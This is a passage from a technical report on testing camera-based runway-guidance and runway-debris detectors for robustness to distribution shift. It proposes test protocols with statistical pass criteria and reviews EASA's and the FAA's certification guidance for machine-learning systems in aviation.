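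Yoo and colleagues designed a method specifically for object detectors. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the most confident ones and discards the rest. If a confident box is surrounded by other confident proposals, it is probably correct. If a low-confidence box has proposals that agree closely on its position, it probably does not contain an object. Yoo and colleagues average these two signals over a set of images and convert them into an estimated mAP with a linear formula, which they fit to altered versions of labelled datasets.

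On datasets left out of the fitting, the estimates were typically off by 4.61 mAP points for vehicles and 3.57 for pedestrians. A simple adaptation of Garg and colleagues' method was off by 9.17 points for vehicles. The results are useful, but the errors grew as the corruptions became more severe. The errors are also large relative to the mAP on the corrupted vehicle images, which ranged only from about 0 to 40. When Yoo and colleagues estimated AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the error for one vehicle detector was 10.18 points.

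The method has a more basic problem with debris, because a missed bolt may leave no proposals to examine. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) instead uses the mix of classes in the training data as a reference, and most of its estimated error rates were within 10 percentage points of the true rates. That reference would be badly wrong for debris, which is common in training images and very rare on a runway.

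Measuring a change in the images does not show how it affects accuracy either. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. When customers' activity really dropped in the simulation, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to within 0.01. When a simulated database fault only made customers look less active, the estimate was off by 0.16, whereas assuming no change would have given an error of 0.09. Similarly, runway images may become darker because the aircraft now lands at dusk or because the camera is failing, and the same estimator may not suit both cases.

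Label-free estimates can therefore help testers decide which operational images to label first, but they should not count towards passing a test. They save little labelling time for runways, because at Daedalean's rate of 20 seconds per image, a trained person can label 200 images in just over an hour. Labelling missed debris is harder, because someone may have to search the pavement.

### A protocol for a runway detector

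The following protocol is for a detector that advises a pilot by day. No single source contains the whole protocol. The last column gives the published basis for each part, and "proposal" marks steps and numbers synthesised from the evidence and calculations above.

| Part | Procedure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | List every ODD parameter with its range and expected frequency, and record it for each approach | Cappi and colleagues; Werner and colleagues |
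| Airports | Before training, draw 91 test airports by lottery from those the operator will use | proposal |
| Approaches | Fly ten to each airport, on different days and in different seasons | proposal |
| Separation | Keep every image of the test airports out of training and validation | Balduzzi and colleagues, who held out whole runways |
| Camera | Fly part of the test with a camera and an aircraft that supplied no training images | proposal |
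| Metrics | Distance at which guidance starts, longest interruption, largest position error, and time with wrong guidance and no warning | adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues |
| Pass criteria | No approach with wrong guidance and no warning; guidance on at least eight of the ten approaches at every airport | proposal |
| Stress tests | Simulate single changes, then combinations; apply corruptions at five strengths; search for failures. The system must withdraw guidance before the position error exceeds its limit | methods from Lindén and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues; pass criterion is a proposal |

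The metrics apply to the whole system because a high AP does not ensure an accurate position. Measuring them requires a reference position several times more accurate than the permitted error. The GPS from Daedalean's Florida flights would be too imprecise for a strict error limit.

Wrong guidance without a warning is the most serious failure, so the protocol allows none. Lost guidance is less serious, and a strict limit on it can reject good detectors. Suppose a detector provides guidance on 98% of approaches at every airport. If the test required guidance on at least nine of ten approaches at each of 91 airports, the detector would fail by chance about 77% of the time. If the test required at least eight of ten, it would fail about 8% of the time.

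The protocol requires 910 approaches. At 90 seconds each, that is about 23 hours with a runway in view, plus much more time flying between airports. Airbus' published collection has 268 approaches to 105 airports, so the number of airports the protocol needs is realistic for a large manufacturer, but it would have to reserve most of the airports in its collection for testing. Even a perfect result would support only the claim that fewer than 5% of the operator's airports have unnoticed wrong guidance on one approach in ten or more, which is much too weak for an aircraft that lands without a pilot.

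After deployment, the following events should trigger a retest. These triggers are also proposals:

- The developers retrain the network, even with only a few new images. They then have to repeat the stress tests too.
- The operator changes the camera, its position, its exposure settings or the computer that runs the network.
- The operator adds destinations or extends the ODD. New airports need their own random sample.
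- The monitor rejects twice as many images at some airport as it did on average in the test.
- A pilot reports wrong guidance that came without a warning. The operator should suspend the system in similar conditions until engineers find the cause.

If engineers have used the old test results to improve the detector, a retest needs new airports or new flights. Otherwise they would gradually fit the detector to the test.

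### A protocol for a debris detector

A debris detector usually stays at one airport, so its operator can test it where it will work instead of relying on a sample of other airports. Tests at held-out airports still show a developer how much local adjustment a new customer will need. The final decision should depend on a local test with two parts, one for missed objects and one for false alarms. This protocol is a proposal, except for the FAA's limit on false alarms.

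| Part | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Objects | Use debris that staff have collected at the airport, and include categories absent from training. The manufacturer must not choose or see the objects beforehand |
| Groups | Test dry and wet pavement, by day and at night, with familiar and unfamiliar categories, which makes eight groups |
| Placement | Place 76 objects per group, one at a time and at random positions, including beside cracks, lights and painted markings |
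| Clean pavement | Run the system in normal operation for 30 days in each season, and have staff check every alarm |
| Metrics | Share of objects found in each group, time until the alarm, and false alarms per day |
| Pass criteria | At most three misses in each group, no miss of a metal strip as long as the one that cut Concorde's tyre, and at most 20 false alarms in 30 days |

If a system misses at most three of 76 objects, we can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of such objects. A smaller test of 29 objects with no misses would support the same conclusion, but a good system would often fail it. A system that finds 99% of objects in every group has a 94% chance of passing all eight groups with 76 objects each, but only about a 10% chance with 29 each. The calculation assumes that the placements are independent, so the objects should not lie in rows, as the golf balls did at Chicago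 O'Hare.

The collected debris is a better sample than objects chosen by a manufacturer, but it leaves out anything staff have always overlooked. Testers should therefore add a few small, pavement-coloured objects and score them separately.

The FAA allows a camera system one false alarm per day. If false alarms occur independently, 20 in 30 days are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.97 per day at 95% confidence, just within the limit. But false alarms often recur at the same crack or painted line, so staff should also record how many different places caused them.

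Resurfacing, repainting, a moved camera and new software should each trigger a retest. So should the first winter, if the original test took place in summer. Staff can count false alarms every month, since they have to check the alarms anyway. Misses are harder to notice. Whenever an inspector finds an object that the system had a chance to detect, staff should keep it and place it on the runway again in similar conditions. If the system misses it again, they should add its category to the next test.

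### Shifts that nobody listed

No list of shifts is complete, so a detector may pass every test only because the list omits the shifts it would fail on. Cappi and colleagues accept that a description of the operating conditions could become endless. They also mention a road-vehicle standard that separates the operational design domain (ODD) from the conditions a system may actually meet, and they say nobody can fully specify those conditions.

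Testing at randomly chosen airports can reveal some failures caused by features missing from the engineers' list, because each airport has its own pavement, lights, haze and nearby roads. If an unlisted feature makes the detector fail at 10% of airports, a random sample of 59 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If the feature occurs at only 1% of airports, the sample will miss all of them 55% of the time. Random selection also cannot cover features that do not exist yet, such as a new type of runway light that airports install next year.

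For rare and future shifts, the operator has to limit the harm from failures that the tests did not predict. An airline could start in clear daylight, with a pilot who can see the runway, and allow guidance only at airports where the detector has passed a test. It could then add airports and conditions one at a time. This gives up some of the benefit of a system meant to land almost anywhere. Familiar airports can also change, so crews would have to report new lights, markings and construction work before the next approach relies on the camera.

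## What do regulators and standards require?

EASA, the European regulator, also wants to start with uses in which a pilot can catch the detector's mistakes. Under its current guidance, it would consider a neural network that advises a pilot during the approach, but not yet one that lands the aircraft itself. EASA asks developers to define the ODD, show that their data represent it, bound the generalisation gap and monitor the inputs in operation. The guidance is not yet law, and it leaves the numerical limits to the developer. The FAA, the US regulator, has set numerical limits for debris detectors since 2009, but they apply to a short list of test objects.

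### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

The main standard for aviation software, DO-178C, tells engineers to split each requirement into smaller ones until a few lines of code can meet each one. Every line must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement needs a test. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in the code can change the outcome on its own.

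Suppose software is required to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. The code compares the height with 500, and engineers might test it at 499, 500 and 501 feet. They don't need to test other heights, such as 312 feet, because they can read the code and see that it treats 312 the same way as 499.

Checking that tests run every line of code and that each line traces to a requirement doesn't work for a trained network. The network's code multiplies and adds numbers in much the same order for every image, so one image runs nearly all of it. Each line can trace to a requirement such as "multiply the inputs by the stored weights". But the network's behaviour depends on the values of millions of weights, and no single weight traces to a requirement such as "find runways in haze". An engineer cannot tell from reading the weights whether the network treats a runway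 at dusk like the same runway at noon.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, accepts that breaking down requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of machine-learning systems. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* goes further and calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying them. It is unsuitable for the network's weights, but EASA keeps requirement-driven methods for the program that runs the network, where they can still catch a memory fault or a wrong unit conversion.

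### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes up through tests of larger and larger parts. In their 2020 report, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for training, which makes a W. They call the aim "learning assurance", meaning planned evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network generalises well enough. Cima and colleagues describe these steps:

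1. Engineers write the requirements for the part of the system that contains the network.
2. They collect, label and divide the data.
3. They choose the metrics, the candidate network designs and the training software.
4. They train networks and compare them on the validation set.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set and study its failures.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
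7. They check that the converted network still performs as required.
8. A separate check confirms that they used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. They test the whole system against its requirements in the conventional way.

Engineers check the completeness and representativeness of the data at step 2 and again at step 8. Step 5 mainly concerns generalisation, and step 7 covers it again for the converted network. In its later guidance, EASA also asks developers to propose a bound on the generalisation gap at step 3, before training.

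The 2020 report used a landing guidance system as its example. The second project, which ended in 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft and focused on steps 6 and 7 and on monitoring. Cima and colleagues call a check that inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". The guarantee therefore depends on the runtime monitor as well as the test. This is a weak point for runway detection, since the detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that three monitors accepted in the experiment by Dario and colleagues.

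### EASA's objectives

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper published in March 2024, turns the W-shaped development process into numbered objectives. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. Level 2 systems can act on their own while a person oversees and can override them. The table quotes the parts most relevant to distribution shift. An "AI/ML constituent" is the part of the system that contains the network, and "OoD" means out-of-distribution.

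| Objective | EASA's wording | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | requirements for "ODD monitoring and performance monitoring" and "detection of OoD input data" | specify when the system must reject an image |
| DA-03 | "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD" | list distances, angles, weather and image brightness |
| DA-04 | requirements for "the completeness and representativeness of the data sets" | state how much night or haze the data must contain |
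| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | bound the gap between measured and expected error |
| LM-11 | "provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | retrain with other random seeds and compare |
| LM-12 | verify "the stability of the trained model", covering the whole ODD | add camera noise to images from every part of the ODD |
| LM-13 | verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | test in fog and snow, and on unfamiliar scenes |
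| LM-14 | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" | check the LM-04 bound on new images |
| DM-08 | "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets" | check that the test set covers the whole ODD |

EASA will not accept every application that meets these objectives. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level based on the worst failure it could cause, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA says it will at first accept networks trained on labelled data only at level C or below. Balduzzi and colleagues rate wrong guidance without a warning as major (level C) when the system advises a pilot and catastrophic (level A) when it lands the aircraft itself. EASA could therefore accept a network for advising a pilot but not, at first, the same network for landing the aircraft.

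Engineers can normally give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow such reductions inside the part of the system that contains the neural network. This seems sensible, since two networks trained on the same runways may well make the same mistakes.

The concept paper also excludes networks that keep learning in operation, which rules out test-time adaptation. MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, similarly recommends that early networks stay fixed and operate within a defined operational design domain (ODD).

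### What the generalisation objectives leave open

Under EASA's objective LM-04, developers should provide a probabilistic limit on the generalisation gap, such as Hoeffding's bound. For now, EASA points developers to bounds based on a large test set instead of on the network's complexity. Under LM-14, they should then check the proposed bound on test images.

Neither objective addresses distribution shift by itself, because the bound applies in operation only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the aircraft will encounter. EASA addresses this assumption elsewhere by asking that data sets be sampled independently and "according to the right distribution".

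For a few measured quantities, such as altitude or time of day, engineers can use ordinary statistics to test whether a data set comes from the intended distribution. For whole images, EASA accepts that nobody can list all possible backgrounds, and it suggests using a program to estimate whether the data set comes from that distribution. The program still needs examples of the distribution, so it can't confirm that engineers chose the right one.

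EASA explains that for safety-related uses the test set should have "no common data point" with the training and validation sets. This rule is weaker than it appears, because a random split of video frames meets that wording but puts near-copies of training frames in the test set. Requiring test data to come from separate airports would be simpler. For less critical uses, EASA suggests that some overlap between the sets might be acceptable.

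EASA also wants performance results for all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, would give almost ten million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs of ranges from different parameters. Fewer than 50 well-chosen images can cover all of those pairs. Testing pairs can reveal failures that varying one parameter at a time misses, but one image per pair is very little evidence.

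The objective on the stability of learning (LM-11) fits the problem of underspecification well, because EASA names random initialisation as one source of instability that developers may consider. But the fifty copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained would have looked very stable on ordinary photographs, so trained models need to be compared on shifted images too.

### When a new airport needs a new approval

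EASA treats a move to a new environment as a change that may need its own approval, and gives the example of a function approved for one airport and then used at another. The developer can keep the network's design and training requirements, but the objectives on collecting, labelling and checking data apply again, as do those on generalisation and robustness.

A debris detector approved for one airport would fall under this rule. That agrees with Shaffer and colleagues' finding that pavement differs enough between runways to justify a separate network for each. A landing system is a harder case, because its developer would probably seek approval for all runways with standard markings. A new airport would then already be inside the ODD and might require no new data. The breadth of the first approval therefore determines how much evidence EASA sees about each airport, which is a strong reason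 to choose the original test airports at random.

### From guidance to rules

EASA can already approve individual projects under a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, which it finalised in April 2022. Regulators use special conditions for features not foreseen in the ordinary rules. EASA can also refer to the concept paper in a particular certification project.

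General rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation period. The group that helped draft the proposal included the FAA, Boeing and Thales, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

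EASA described the proposal's main demands in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and show that their data "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". For generalisation, they would have to verify performance and robustness and keep their data sets independent. To monitor systems in service, they would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records. Systems would still be forbidden to learn during operation, so developers would retrain them offline and release each update through a controlled process.

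These requirements are close to those in the concept paper, on which EASA based its proposal. The proposal is meant for all of aviation, so it doesn't specify how many airports a runway detector must be tested on. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the general framework to existing rules for aircraft, operations and other fields.

The consultation on NPA 2025-07, EASA's November 2025 proposal, was due to close in February 2026. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Kuala Lumpur conference lists the NPA among recent work and still describes it as a proposal. The paper reports no outcome of the consultation and does not mention a second proposal.

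Rules for debris detectors may take longer. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* schedules aerodromes for the last of four subtasks, after the fields named in the AI Act. The concept paper lists debris detection as a use case but describes it in less than a page, while Daedalean's landing system takes up about 14.

In June, EASA (2026) announced a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3, in which the responsible person may be remote or absent, and so begins to address aircraft that land without a pilot. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035.

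### The joint standard

Regulators usually leave detailed methods to industry standards. EUROCAE, a European body, and the US-based SAE are jointly writing the standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September.

The committee had hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. Its title has also changed, and now refers to systems "implemented with Machine Learning" rather than products "implementing AI". Separate reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so developers may have to wait six months after the standard is published for its official examples.

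### Criticisms of EASA's approach

One complaint is that EASA tells developers what to show but not how. Werner and colleagues wrote their framework for defining an ODD because, they say, developers get no further guidance on the concepts at the centre of learning assurance. EASA answers that research projects and industry standards will supply the methods. This is only partly convincing so far, because the industry standard is unfinished and MLEAP, the research project EASA relies on most, concluded that methods for judging completeness and representativeness still need rigorous expert analysis.

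EASA sets no numerical limits for stability and robustness. It has applicants define acceptable levels themselves, on the grounds that these depend on the use. A debris detector and a landing system do need different limits, but two companies with nearly identical landing systems could also propose very different ones, and EASA would have to judge each proposal without a common reference.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It also warned that a network may produce invented answers outside its operational design domain without alerting the crew.

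EASA agrees that AI must not lower the level of safety, but accepts that developers will not always be able to explain a network fully. It asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. For a landing system, that could be an independent position source or a strict limit on when the crew may use the guidance. This is more practical than the pilots' position, since banning everything that nobody can fully trace would exclude deep networks altogether. But EASA's approach depends on the other safeguards working when the network fails. A pilot who has seen a hundred correct approaches may be slow to doubt the next one, and EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

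Checking during operation that a system is within its operational design domain (ODD) is also difficult. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the certification guidance as requiring supervision of the environment and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. Supervision is feasible only for quantities that sensors measure, and no single image can confirm the match.

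### The FAA and Overarching Properties

The FAA's 2024 AI safety roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It separates systems that finish learning before release from those that continue to learn in service, and relies on existing aviation requirements and industry standards where they fit.

FAA research is also exploring a different kind of evidence. The report by Paul and colleagues on a runway alignment system applies the Overarching Properties, which specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry developed as an alternative to following a prescribed process. The developer has to argue that the system has three properties:

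- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is the behaviour that people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what its specification says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the specification does not require causes no unacceptable harm.

Distribution shift matters most for correctness, because night and rain are foreseeable operating conditions. Paul and colleagues' network was much less accurate at night, so to argue soundly that it is correct, a developer would have to explain why its errors at night are acceptable or exclude night from the specification.

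Innocuity is difficult because a network's weights do not separate into needed and unneeded ones. In ordinary software, engineers can find and remove code that no requirement calls for. But TaxiNet's unwanted reaction to the aircraft's own shadow came from the same weights that located the centreline. Engineers can therefore test for known shortcuts, but they can't show by inspection that none are left.

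Under the Overarching Properties, a developer claiming that a landing system works at unfamiliar airports might argue that it succeeded at 59 airports, that these were drawn by lottery from all destinations, and that the tests would have exposed any failure. A reviewer can challenge each step, for example by pointing out that nobody tested in winter. Under EASA's objectives, the developer would divide the same evidence among the objectives for the operational design domain, the data and generalisation, and could complete each one without stating why the results apply to an untested airport.

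A well-written argument can hide a false premise, so this approach depends on reviewers who know enough to find it. A fixed list is more predictable for developers and makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient topic. EASA does not want its list used mechanically, though, and says in the Kuala Lumpur paper that its themes are most useful when "considered together, rather than as separate checklists". Developers could combine the two approaches by using EASA's objectives to decide which evidence to collect and an explicit argument to explain what the evidence supports.

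Paul and colleagues aim for level A, which EASA excludes for now, but their work is research and does not commit the FAA to approving such a system.

### The FAA's specification for debris detectors

The FAA's advisory circular on debris detection equipment, published in 2009, takes a much more concrete approach. Airports that buy such equipment with federal grants have to follow it. A system must detect two standard targets, an unpainted metal cylinder 3.1 centimetres high and 3.8 centimetres across, and a white, grey or black ball the size of a golf ball. It must also find 90% of a group of ten objects placed within a square 30 metres wide:

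- a chunk of asphalt or concrete
- part of a runway light
- an adjustable wrench
- a deep socket from a socket set
- a piece of aircraft tyre
- a bent metal strip
- a fuel cap
- a lug nut
- a piece of hydraulic line
- a piece of white plastic pipe

The system must locate each object to within 5 metres. It must work by day, at night, and at dawn and dusk, in clear and bad weather. It may raise at most one false alarm per day, averaged over 90 days, if staff can check alarms through a camera, and three per day if they cannot.

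This is a useful minimum, and it explicitly covers some covariate shifts, but the 90% rule is lenient. A system that never detects tyre rubber can pass every time, because it may miss one object in ten. A system with only an 80% chance of detecting each object would pass a single trial 38% of the time, if its misses are independent.

How a detector works determines whether its results on the ten listed objects are evidence that it can detect others. A radar's response depends largely on an object's size, shape and material, so detecting a wrench and a lug nut is reasonable evidence that it will detect a steel bolt of similar size, but weaker evidence that it will detect a plastic bag. For a network trained on clean pavement, all ten objects are new, so detecting them is evidence that it can detect other unfamiliar debris, at least debris that contrasts as much with the pavement.

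The FAA's ten-object test is weakest for a network trained on labelled debris. The list of objects is public, and Munyer and colleagues chose FOD-A's categories from FAA documents, so a detector trained on that dataset has probably learned many of the listed objects. It could pass the test and still miss something outside the list, such as a crashed drone. If the ten objects were a random sample of all debris and the detector found all ten, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than about 26% of debris. Because they are not a random sample, the test does not support even that limit for objects outside the list.
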